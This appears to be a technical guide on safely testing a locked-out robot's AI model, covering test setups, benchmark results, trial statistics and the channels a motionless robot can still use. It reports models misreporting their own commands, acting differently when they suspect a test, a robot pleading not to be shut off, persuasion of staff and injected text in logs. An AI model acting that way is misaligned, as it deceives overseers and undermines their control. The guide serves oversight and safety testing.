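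There is a case for using both a fixed monitor and an AI reviewer on a working robot. An AI reviewer might flag a robot handing someone a knife blade first, which a fixed monitor would miss. Zhu and colleagues added a second AI model that reviewed each task, each action and each irreversible step before the robot carried it out. With this reviewer in place, four of the six models they tested caused no harm in the physical robot trials, though these covered only 13 tasks. Their system gives the main model permission for one step at a time, and the permission expires when that step ends.

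A lockout is different because it depends only on whether the key is in LOCK and requires no judgement about the scene. Leaving AI out of that decision doesn't reduce performance, since the robot isn't supposed to be moving anyway. The arguments for Halos concern robots that have to keep working around people, so they don't justify letting an AI system end a lockout.

AI can still be useful for triggering a stop. ER 2 calls a safety tool to halt a robot when someone is near, according to The Robot Report. On the example humanoid, that tool could drop the voltage on the stop-request wire. A false alarm would waste a few minutes of work. If the model missed a person, the robot would be no less safe than without the tool, provided that nobody had removed other protection because of it. With this setup, ER 2 could no longer resume work on its own once the person had left, because someone would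 have to clear the stored stop first.

Even a very reliable model should not have the power to release the lock. UA.News reports that Google DeepMind tested its newest system with 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot do something dangerous. With Gemini 4 Argon, the system had a safety rate of 98.8%, against 73.5% for ER 2. The remaining 1.2% is still 18 prompts. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of succeeding within 58 attempts. A few unsafe responses are tolerable when other safeguards stand between the model and the motors, but if the model could release the lock, a single unsafe response would be enough to release it.

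AI has one useful role at the moment of release, which is to block it. If a technician turns the key to RUN while a colleague's arm is behind the robot's knee, a camera system that detects the arm can use the stop-request wire to keep the motors off. This follows the same rule as before, because the AI can only prevent motion. The team should decide in advance what to do when a faulty camera blocks every release. Otherwise, someone will eventually bypass the wire to get the robot working, and may forget to reconnect it.

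## Testing the model while the robot cannot move

Once the motors are locked and someone has the key, engineers can start giving the model tasks. On many robots, the VLA model receives the positions and speeds of the joints along with the camera images, as Li, Yin and colleagues explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Developers train most VLA models to imitate recordings of successful work, in which the arm moves when it receives a command. But when the model commands a locked robot's hand to move forward, the cameras and joint sensors show that the hand hasn't moved.

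The example humanoid's model produces its first 50 actions from an ordinary view of the table, so they are fairly good evidence of what it would do if the robot could move. It produces the next 50 after a second in which none of its commands moved the robot, which probably never happens in its training recordings. It might repeat the command, choose a more distant target or stop, and any of these could be a reaction to the lock. Engineers should therefore give most weight to the first 50 actions and clear the model's context before the next trial.

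The parking posture also changes what the model sees. If sitting down lowers the example robot's head camera by half a metre, a table of normal height looks too high. Lowering the table by the same amount restores most of the usual view.

Engineers can choose among four arrangements, listed here from the least to the most realistic. The motors stay locked in all of them.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | What happens to its commands | Best use |
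|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | A written description of the scene | The model only describes what it would do | Finding out what the model knows |
| Replay | Recorded images, joint readings and instructions | A program compares them with the recorded commands | Reproducing an incident or checking an update |
| Logged commands | Live images and joint readings from the locked robot | A program stores them and sends nothing to the drives | Seeing how the model starts a task in the real room |
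| Simulated body | Images and joint readings from a simulator | They move the simulated robot | Following a task to its end |

### How much a text test misses

An engineer can test the model without a robot by describing a scene in text, giving an instruction and asking for a plan, and can run hundreds of variations in an afternoon. The answers show whether the model can identify hazards, such as a pressurised can that may explode on a hot burner, but they are a poor guide to whether it will put the can there when controlling a robot.

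Sun and colleagues measured this gap with a benchmark called RoboHarm. They gave seven current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same five tasks and changed only how each model took part. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water, and to pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. These are the refusal rates in text and in simulation:

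| How the model took part | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| A user asks for written instructions | 73% |
| A written prompt says the model controls a robot, and asks for its plan | 84% |
| The model writes a program for the robot, without seeing images | 25% |
| It sees camera images and commands the grippers' positions | 19% |
| The same, with a written list of the objects | 18% |
| It sees camera images and commands joint angles | 19% |

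The team then ran six of the models on a real two-armed robot. With gripper control, the models refused 18% of 612 trials, compared with 19% in simulation. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused 41% of 252 real trials, compared with 31% in simulation. This ten-point gap could be chance, because it is about 1.6 times the standard error and the design allowed for only 75 simulated trials of those three models. Part of the gap came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its real toaster trials under joint control because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool.

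Missing information doesn't explain why the models refused less often when they controlled the robot than when they answered in text. With the objects named, they refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 text samples, the toaster task in 53 and the burner task in 51. Given the same list of objects and control of the grippers, they refused none of the three. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control and still tried to pour in 18 of them. None of the 174 burner runs in which a model complied contained any mention of pressure, explosion or flammability.

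A good result in text is therefore not enough reason to let a model move the robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on the real robot. A bad result in text can also mislead. Both Claude models gave instructions for the doll task every time a user asked in text. On the robot, the four models outside OpenAI's Sol line refused 70 of 78 doll trials, so the two Claude models must have refused most of theirs.

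The agreement between simulation and hardware is more encouraging, but each task had only one wording, and each combination of model, task and interface had only five simulated trials. Another language model labelled the simulated results. The overall percentage also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the real robot with gripper control, the models refused the doll task in 59% of trials and the toaster task in none of 120 trials. The drop in refusals from text to control is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the 18% figure is not an estimate of how often robots in general would refuse.

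### The same scenario in text and simulation

A text test becomes more useful if the model can call tools and receive sensor readings, even invented ones. Bajrami and colleagues did this in the sessions described earlier. When a model requested the distance to the nearest person, a program returned a scripted value. The model then had to choose whether to move and how fast.

A later experiment repeated the scenario with a simulated Unitree G1, in which tool calls drove a physics-based walking controller. Each model again had five sessions with its full history and five with a summary of the older part. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rule in 500 commands under either condition. A small open model, qwen3:8b, was still the worst, with 180 violations when it had its full history, compared with 156 in the text version.

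The ranking of the models therefore held, but one of the study's main results is less secure. Summarizing the history nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations in text, whereas in simulation they fell slightly, from 34 to 29 over five sessions. The team treats the simulation as a replication because most violations again involved the speed limit near people. That is fair for the type of error, but the simulation doesn't support the claim that summaries make this model break more rules. An engineer who sees an update change a violation count in text should repeat the comparison with a simulated body before acting on it.

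This benchmark has produced minimal hardware evidence. The team disconnected the camera of a real G1 once, and the robot withheld movement as the rules required. A different model, qwen3:30b, was controlling the robot, so the test doesn't show whether the other models' text results carry over to hardware. In simulation, qwen3:30b had no violations, but it achieved this by refusing 62% of commands outright. A test set needs plenty of harmless requests to expose a model that looks safe only because it refuses so many commands.

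The logs also show why testers should score commands rather than explanations. With a person 0.6 m away and a speed limit of 30%, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected an order to move at 50%, but it had sent the movement command at that speed. Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times in one turn and never finished its reply, a fault that a test of final answers alone would have missed. The team then capped each turn at 20 tool calls, which is a sensible precaution for any of these arrangements.

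### Replaying recordings

In a replay test, the model receives images, joint readings and instructions recorded during a real working session, and a program logs the model's commands. After each chunk, the model gets the next part of the recording regardless of what it commanded. If the example robot carried out every chunk in full, a ten-minute recording contains about 600 decisions. An engineer can run two versions of a model on the same recording and see at which of the 600 decisions their commands differ.

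Replay is particularly useful after an incident. The team can give a copy of the model the exact inputs that preceded the bad command, and repeat this perhaps 50 times because many models choose their output partly at random. If the command recurs in 40 of the 50 runs, the team can change one input at a time, such as the wording of the instruction or an object in the picture, until the model stops producing the command. If the command never recurs, the motion controller or a drive is more likely to be the cause, although the model may still have made a rare error.

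A model can closely match a recording and still fail at the job. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a VLA model's commands were within centimetres of recorded commands that weren't in its training data. When the same model controlled a simulated arm, it failed in every run. Its small errors changed its next inputs, which led to larger errors, and within 23 steps it commanded a position that the arm couldn't reach.

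*Where to Look* (2026) measures the gap between performance on replayed steps and on complete attempts in a simpler task, moving a viewpoint towards a target. The model chose the right action in 72.1% of replayed steps but reached the target in only 9.4% of complete attempts, each of about 30 steps. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would finish only 74% of 30-step tasks if any mistake made the attempt fail. Success therefore depends as much on recovering from mistakes as on avoiding them, and recordings of successful work contain few mistakes to recover from.

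Replay scores track success when the differences between models are large. *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) trained 50 versions of a robot model and compared their errors on recordings with their success in about 350,000 simulated attempts. The rank correlation was −0.98, so versions with smaller errors almost always succeeded more often. But the score was unreliable for versions of similar quality. When a model was given ten steps of history instead of five, its average error fell by about 4%, but its success rate also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%.

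In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, a simulated robot had to sort blocks and then press a button. One version arranged the blocks correctly in 99 of 100 trials but completed the task in only 13, because in the other 86 it didn't push the button down the required 5 mm. A shortfall of a few millimetres at the end can make the whole task fail, but it could easily go unnoticed in an error score averaged over thousands of arm movements.

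Real arms have the same problem. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every model tested on a UR5, an industrial arm, drifted off course or stalled when it had to act on the results of its own movements, even if its predictions on recordings had been stable. Recordings also can't show how people would react to the model's movements, as *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out for robots that work with people. If the model would have moved towards someone who then stepped back, the recording still shows what they originally did. A good replay score therefore only justifies moving on to a more realistic test, though a poor one is a good reason to reject an update.

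### Live cameras, discarded commands

The locked robot is useful when a test has to include the real room's lighting and clutter and the robot's own camera faults. The cameras and joint sensors stay on, and the model receives a real instruction. Its commands go to a logging program instead of the motion bus, because some commands sent to the unpowered motors could remain in a queue and run when power returns. The speaker stays off unless the test needs it.

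A VLA model usually needs no reply from the logging program, but a reasoning model that calls a "move arm" tool will wait for one. Replying "Done" would contradict the camera images, and an error message would encourage the model to try again. "Command received" is true and reveals little about whether the arm moved. The simplest solution is to end the trial at the first movement command, before the model receives images showing that the arm did not move.

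A program can use the joint angles logged from one second of commands to calculate where the hand would have gone and check whether it would have passed too close to a person or a hot surface. But if the hand starts 60 cm from a bottle and would move at 0.3 m/s, the first chunk covers only half the distance and doesn't include the grip. To test the grip, someone has to move the arm beside the bottle by hand and start a new trial. The motor disconnect has to be padlocked while that person is touching the robot.

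This method is well suited to testing refusals because most of them come early. Sun and colleagues recorded 214 safety refusals on their real robot, and only 12 came partway through a task. A locked robot could therefore have shown about 94% of the refusals. In 11 of the 12 later refusals, the warning sign was already legible in the first image. A locked robot would miss cases in which the model notices a hazard only after a wrist camera gets close.

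Testers also have to distinguish a refusal from an inability to do the task. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of scenes that require almost the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. A model that does the safe task and declines the dangerous one shows some judgement. On a real arm, a model trained only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of them and 39.6% of the matched dangerous ones, so it had learned the movements but hardly any restraint. After training on examples of refusal, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones.

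The same study counted an attempt once the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object, and a commitment once the robot reached the point where harm was nearly unavoidable. In simulation, one model completed a dangerous plug-insertion task slightly less often than another (34% against 36%) but reached commitment much more often (62% against 46%). Its lower completion rate was due to clumsiness and did not make it safer. A locked arm cannot move toward an object, so testers have to apply the same distances to the path that the logged commands would have produced.

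A score based on physical harm is useless here because every model would get full marks. Inactivity can distort results even on robots that move. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that broke no safety rule in about 80% of simulated runs but completed the task in fewer than 2%. In between half and four-fifths of the apparently safe runs, the robot never touched an object involved in the task. In the runs where it did touch one, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. For a logged-command test, the equivalent measure is the share of trials with an unsafe command, counting only trials in which the model tried to move.

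Logged-command tests share the main weakness of replay, which is that the model never has to deal with the results of its own movements. They can show that a model aims for the wrong object or ignores a person, but not that it would finish the task without dropping anything.

### A simulated body

To watch the model carry out a whole task, the engineers have to connect it to a simulated robot. They disconnect the real sensors from the model and feed it images and joint readings from a simulator on another computer. The model's commands move the simulated arm, and the next images show the result. The real robot stays locked because a wrong network setting could send the same commands to its drives.

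The simulator usually has to produce both the joint readings and the camera images, with the same delays as the real sensors. Keeping the live cameras would save work, but the joint readings would indicate a raised arm while the images showed one at rest. An engineer should first run a task that the real robot performs reliably. If the model fails that task in simulation, the simulator needs fixing before anyone can trust its other results.

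A physics simulator calculates contact and gravity, but somebody has to build a digital version of every object. A video model can avoid this work by generating the images directly. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted its Veo video model to predict a two-armed robot's four camera views from the commanded arm positions. The robot's VLA model sent one-second chunks of 50 actions, the same format that the example humanoid uses.

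The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight model versions. Veo ranked the versions correctly, but its predicted success rates were too low. The simulations also showed dangerous behaviour that the team reproduced with props on the real robot. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere, so a person needs to watch the video before believing a reported failure.

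Other comparisons also suggest that simulators are good at ranking models. They report correlations, which measure how closely simulated and real scores rise together, with a maximum of 1. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator reached 0.989 across eight models. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, but its result for opening and closing things is much less certain. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation but only 0.74 across all task types. The most relevant result for a team is therefore one on tasks like its own. Even when the correlation is high, simulated scores can be consistently too high or too low.

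Safety violations are harder to predict from simulation than success is. Peng and colleagues ran matched tests in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 trials in each of twelve conditions. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for how often the robot broke a safety rule. Small samples may explain some of this, since a 10% violation rate measured over 30 trials has a standard error of more than five percentage points. The judging may also have contributed, because people judged the real trials and software judged the simulated ones. But the same kinds of accident occurred in both, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer. Testers can therefore use a simulator to discover kinds of accident, but its accident rate isn't reliable enough to use in a risk assessment.

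This seems to conflict with RoboHarm, where refusals in simulation closely matched those on the real robot. The results probably differ because refusing depends mainly on the instruction and the first image, while knocking something over depends on friction, weight and a few millimetres of movement. A simulated body should therefore be more reliable for testing what a model chooses to do than for testing how well it carries out the movement.

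The tool messages in a simulation can also report success where the real robot would fail. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, replayed simulated tests on physical smart-home devices and found that a device's reported state could differ from its observable effect. A simulator that always returns "gripper closed" won't show how the model behaves when the real gripper jams, so the engineers should make some simulated commands fail.

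### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model running on a locked robot has plenty of hints, because the joint readings never change, a strap may hang in view of the camera, and an engineer keeps moving the same bottle. If the model behaves more carefully when it notices the test, it will look safer than it is.

*SayDo* (2026) found signs that models sometimes suspect a test in simulated robot control tasks. Where the models' reasoning was visible, these signs appeared in 19% of hazardous tasks posed as a single question and 6% of those that required continuous control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the runs where it didn't.

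If suspicion caused the whole difference and the locked body always revealed the test to the model, the measured rate would be 24% instead of the true 39%. The real effect may be smaller, because obviously dangerous tasks could make a model both more suspicious and more cautious. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it still poured the liquid.

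These figures count only suspicion that appears in the model's visible reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained none, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to judge. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is about models that recognise a test without writing that they do. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple program trained to detect a pattern in the model's internal activity. They can also use steering, which alters that activity to make the model respond as if it were in normal use. Both require access to the model's internals, which users of a remote service such as ER 2 don't have.

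A robotics team could estimate the problem without such access. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute runs ordinary work inside a test environment to separate cues in the task from cues in the surroundings. The robotics team could similarly record everyday jobs, some on the free robot and some on the locked one, then ask a separate copy of the model which recordings came from a test. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the lock is a weak cue, and 90% would mean that it is a strong one. This is a cautious measure, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one during normal work.

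The team can weaken the cue in several ways:

- Ending each trial at the first movement command hides the fact that the body is locked. It costs nothing, but it removes most of the task from the test.
- Keeping the normal system prompt, tools and table, and moving straps out of view, removes many small hints. The tools then have to lead to harmless copies, which take time to build.
- Starting from a recording of real work gives the model a normal history before the test scene appears. The last recorded position has to match the robot's current one, and recordings from homes or workplaces raise privacy problems.
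- Using a simulated body makes the joints respond. It is the most expensive option, and poor images may become a new cue.

Evidence for the realistic approach comes mainly from chat and coding models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers built tests from real conversations with GPT-5.2. Three measures of evaluation awareness were all within 2.6 times their level in normal use, much closer than in traditional tests. Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the setting was more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. Removing cues is therefore worthwhile even if a team doesn't think its model would deliberately behave differently during a test.

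Testers who feed the model recorded or simulated readings should mark them clearly in the test log. Otherwise, an investigator might think an arm movement in those readings happened during the test and conclude that the lock had failed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the example robot's model issues no unsafe command in 300 independent trials. If the true rate of unsafe commands were 1% per trial, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if no unsafe command appears in a reasonably large number of trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

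| Independent trials | Upper limit if none is unsafe | Upper limit if one is unsafe | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 15 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 25 hours |

For a robot that does 200 tasks a day, a limit of 1% allows two unsafe commands a day, which is not very reassuring. A limit of 0.1% still allows one every five days. Reaching that lower limit takes 25 hours of live trials, with someone rearranging the scene each time, so most teams will want to run the bulk of their trials in replay or simulation and use the locked robot for a smaller check.

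After one unsafe command, the team needs about 470 trials in total to get back to a 1% limit, provided there are no more unsafe commands. It can't discard the bad trial, even if someone has explained it. If the team changes the model to fix the fault, it has to restart the count from zero, because the old trials tested a different model.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. The 500 commands in which Claude and Gemini broke no rule in simulation would give a limit of 0.6% if each were a separate trial. But they came from five sessions of 100, and commands in one session share a history. Results can vary widely between sessions. In text, with its full history, GPT-4o-mini had 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations. A tester who ran only one of those sessions would have had a 60% chance of seeing no violations.

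A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a session and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With 100 commands per session and a modest ρ of 0.05, 500 commands count as about 84 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 3.6%. If all the trials in a session had the same outcome, the 500 commands would count as only five trials and the limit would be 45%. Clearing the context between trials helps keep them independent.

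Repeating one scene has a similar effect. From 300 trials with the same bottle on the same table, the team learns a lot about how the model handles that bottle but little about how it would handle a kettle. If the team uses 30 scenes ten times each, the useful number of trials is between 30 and 300, so the limit is between 1% and 9.5%. It is usually better to add scenes than to repeat them, and to choose the new ones from the work the robot will do.

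Trials in which the model does nothing shouldn't count when estimating an upper limit on the rate of unsafe commands. If the model tries to move in only 150 of 300 trials, the upper limit on the unsafe rate when it moves is 2%, not 1%. Comparing two versions of a model takes far more trials than estimating a limit for one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an update that raises the unsafe rate from 1% to 2%, a team needs about 2,300 independent trials of each version. This is a strong reason to automate the replay and simulation tests before the first update arrives.

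## What a motionless robot can still do by communicating

After an actuator lockout, the model can still write a sentence, play it through the speaker or send a command over Wi-Fi. Any harm depends on who or what receives the output and can act on it. Hansen and Xu report tests in which ER 2 directed a task and a person, in place of the VLA model, carried it out by driving the robot remotely. A bystander who acts on a request from a locked robot is in a similar position, because the person makes the movements that the model planned.

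A robot with locked motors can still send information to people nearby, networked devices and online tools, other robots, and whoever later reads the logs. In the layout described earlier, only a person with the key can release the lock. But a recipient can still open a door, start another machine or act on a false report from the robot.

A model can prompt someone to undo the lock without any bad intent. Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask for human help when it is uncertain. That is good behaviour on a working robot, but on a locked one the model may detect that the arm isn't responding and ask someone to fix it. A colleague who doesn't know about the test might try.

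### People within earshot

A single sentence from a robot can change what people do. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid called Nao. The participants planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions, while a hidden experimenter chose its replies from a script. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

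Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead to stay on, 13 (30%) left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. With a group this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. People who switched the robot off took 10 seconds on average after a plea and just under 5 seconds without one. The delay was longest, at about 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike before the plea, though times in that group varied enormously. Five extra seconds are harmless if the robot's motors are already off, but can be dangerous if someone needs to press the emergency stop.

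Technical knowledge may not protect test staff from this effect. The plea delayed people who were enthusiastic about technology, but it had no detectable effect on people who had little enthusiasm for it or strongly negative attitudes to robots. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the enthusiasts were curious about what the robot would do next, and many robot engineers would probably react the same way.

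A clear instruction should help more. Switching Nao off was optional, and three of the 14 people who left it on explained that they had been free to choose. Horstmann and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which every participant obeyed a direct order, whether to give a robot the maximum electric shock or to smash a small one with a hammer. A written rule to press the button whatever the robot says would probably remove most of the effect of its words on trained staff.

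People will also break a security rule for a robot. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, parked a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which had only nine scripted phrases. In some trials, it carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery.

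| Who met the robot | Let the plain robot in | Let the delivery robot in |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| A group | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own responded very differently when the robot appeared to have a purpose. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the delivery robot believed it was delivering cookies. In a laboratory, a request that sounds like routine maintenance may therefore work better than an emotional plea.

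In 15 of the study's 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Some raised the idea only when an interviewer asked about their concerns, so they may not have been thinking of it at the door.

These results only partly apply to trained staff. The students had met a strange robot on their way home, and guarding the door wasn't their job. A test engineer knows what the robot is for and is responsible for what happens to it. Still, the result for groups suggests that having several people in the room is not a safeguard in itself. If a release requires two people, each should check separately.

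A robot can affect people even when the model communicates nothing. Oberlender and Erel (*It was Tragic*, 2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial arm that moved as if it were watching them. A researcher then asked each student to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, while for the rest it slowly folded itself up before its motors went off. Of the 20 students who saw the sudden cut, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold.

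The study measured the students' feelings, not whether they would obey an instruction to press the switch, and it reports no refusals. The students were also reacting minutes after first meeting the robot, so a technician who cuts power to the same robot every day would probably feel much less. But a new technician who dislikes watching the robot collapse might delay cutting the power. Seating the robot first is already the best protection against a fall, and it should also make cutting the power less unpleasant for the technician.

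The slow fold could make a robot slightly harder to switch off the next time. Students who saw it rated the arm as more intelligent, at 3.6 out of 5 instead of 3.1. In an older experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, people hesitated three times as long before switching off a robot that had made agreeable or intelligent suggestions during a game. Even so, preventing a fall matters more than this possible drawback.

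### Long conversations with the model

Engineers who investigate a fault may talk to the model for hours, which gives it far more opportunity to influence them than a scripted plea would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how well AI models and humans persuaded 6,923 people across 18,978 text conversations in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved these ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

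In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI models' lead came from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In one test, the researchers limited the models' replies to about 55 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' pace. The models then did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI.

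The restricted models were still persuasive, since the coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points. The limits removed only about 30% of the AI's effect. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the test can't separate their effects, but length probably matters more. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the study's conditions the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds.

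For test staff, this is good evidence that a long, free conversation can shift someone's judgement, but weak evidence that a model could talk them into releasing a lock. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, which nobody would do with a robot under test. The participants were online volunteers discussing politics, with no procedure to follow and little at stake. A technician can measure the voltage to check whether the motors are dead, rather than rely on a conversation. Expertise helps a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. However, all six models in the study were older than GPT-6 Astra.

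The study offers little support for a short cooling-off period before release. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but they took no measurements in between, so nobody knows how much of it would remain the next morning. A better precaution is to have one person question the model while another, who holds the key and stays out of the conversation, decides from measurements whether to unlock the motors.

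None of these four studies tested whether a robot could persuade trained staff to undo a lockout. Until someone tests this, it is sensible to assume that training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### Networked devices and online tools

A networked device acts on any valid command it receives, so it is easier to influence than a person. A tool that unlocks a door or starts another machine still works when the robot's arms have no power. For each declared tool, the team should ask what is the worst the model could do with it while the robot is locked. Even web search, which seems only to read, sends the text of every query to an outside server. If the robot's speaker is on, someone should unplug any voice-controlled devices in the room.

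In 2026, several AI developers discovered that test systems they had believed to be isolated had live internet access. Network diagrams and software settings show how a system is meant to work, but they don't prove that a link is closed, so the team has to test the link itself.

For the example robot, whose only open channel in safe mode is a cable to a test computer, the following check would take perhaps half an hour:

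1. While the network is still open, send a test message from the model computer to an outside server that the team controls, and confirm that it arrives. Otherwise, a later failure could simply mean that someone mistyped the address.
2. Close the links and repeat the test over every connection the robot has, including the cable, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and any mobile modem. Nothing should arrive.
3. Record all traffic on the cable for the whole session, using a separate device. Stop the test if anything is addressed to a machine other than the test computer.
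4. Repeat the check after every restart or update, because either can turn a radio back on.

The evidence has to come from the outside server and the separate recorder, because the model computer is untrusted and an error message on its screen proves nothing. For the same reason, removing the radio module is much better than switching Wi-Fi off in the computer's settings. If the module is soldered in place, the team can run the test in a shielded room and use a radio receiver to check that the robot isn't transmitting.

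A robot that depends on a remote model can't pass this check because its connection to the model's server has to stay open. The team can still confirm that the robot exchanges traffic only with that server and that the record of tool calls contains nothing unexpected. But the team can't measure what the server can reach and has to rely on the provider for that, which is a good reason to use an onboard model for the riskiest tests when one is available.

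### Other robots

ER 2 can coordinate different kinds of robot in a shared space. Hansen and Xu describe robots that exchange information and hand work to each other, and they show the humanoid Apollo 2 working with a two-armed robot, the Franka F3 Duo. The aim is to complete jobs that no single robot could do.

In a team like this, locking one robot may move its work to another. Suppose the example humanoid puts a hot pan in an unsafe place, and an engineer locks it to find out why. If the same reasoning model also directs a second robot, it may detect that the humanoid has stopped responding and assign the pan to the second robot. This would be ordinary teamwork, but the second robot would carry out the same unsafe plan while nobody was watching it.

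This risk is inferred from how the system works, not from a reported accident. A barrier around the locked robot offers no protection from a second robot that is free to move around the building, and the precautions take little effort. Before the test, the testers should remove the locked robot from the robot team and check that the model under test has no other robot among its tools. If they can't separate them, they should lock every robot that the model directs.

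The drawback is that engineers can't observe real teamwork, where the fault may lie. A simulated partner can partly make up for this. It receives the model's requests and returns plausible replies, but it isn't connected to a real machine.

### Later readers of logs and reports

The model's output can also affect people who never see the robot. An investigator may read the model's account of an incident a week later, or a manager may approve the robot's return to work based on a summary. Increasingly, the first reader is another AI program that summarizes the logs for people.

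A model's reports on its own work can be wrong. Google DeepMind tested whether ER 2 could tell how far a task had progressed by having it sort video frames into five levels. ER 2 chose the right level 57.4% of the time, according to Hansen and Xu. Random guessing would give about 20%, and the company says competing models did worse than ER 2. Still, a log with ten such entries would contain about four errors. ER 2 was much better at finding the moment an event occurred, with 91.3% accuracy. An investigator might therefore give more weight to its note of when a cup fell than to its estimate that a job was 80% complete.

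Readers are poor at noticing such errors. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). These were arguments about policy, and an engineer who checks sensor records has a much better chance of catching a mistake.

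Logs should keep measurements separate from the model's text. A device outside the model's computer records voltages, joint angles and network traffic in one file, and everything the model writes goes into a second, clearly labeled file. Anyone deciding whether to release the robot starts with the measurements. The program that displays the model's writing should show it as plain text, without clickable links.

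If an AI program summarises the logs, it may mistake a sentence in them for an instruction. This could happen by accident, for example if the robot's model copied out a note that someone had left in front of the camera. The summarising program should have no tools, and its summary should go to a person who can check it against the measurements.

Logs sometimes become training data too. A model trained on recordings from a locked robot could learn that its commands have no effect, and clear labels make those recordings easy to leave out.

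### Five settings for communication

The team can adjust the robot's communication to suit each test. The table lists the settings from most to least restrictive, and each one also allows the communication permitted by those above it.

| Setting | What leaves the model computer | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| No output | Movement commands and sensor readings, which go to a recorder that nobody reads until the trial ends | Engineers can't follow the trial or ask questions |
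| Fixed status messages | One sentence a minute from a list that the engineers wrote | The model's reasons |
| Text to one reviewed console | Free text on one screen, which a named reviewer reads before anyone acts on it | Spoken interaction, and some speed |
| Speech | Anything the model says, to everyone within earshot | The use of tools |
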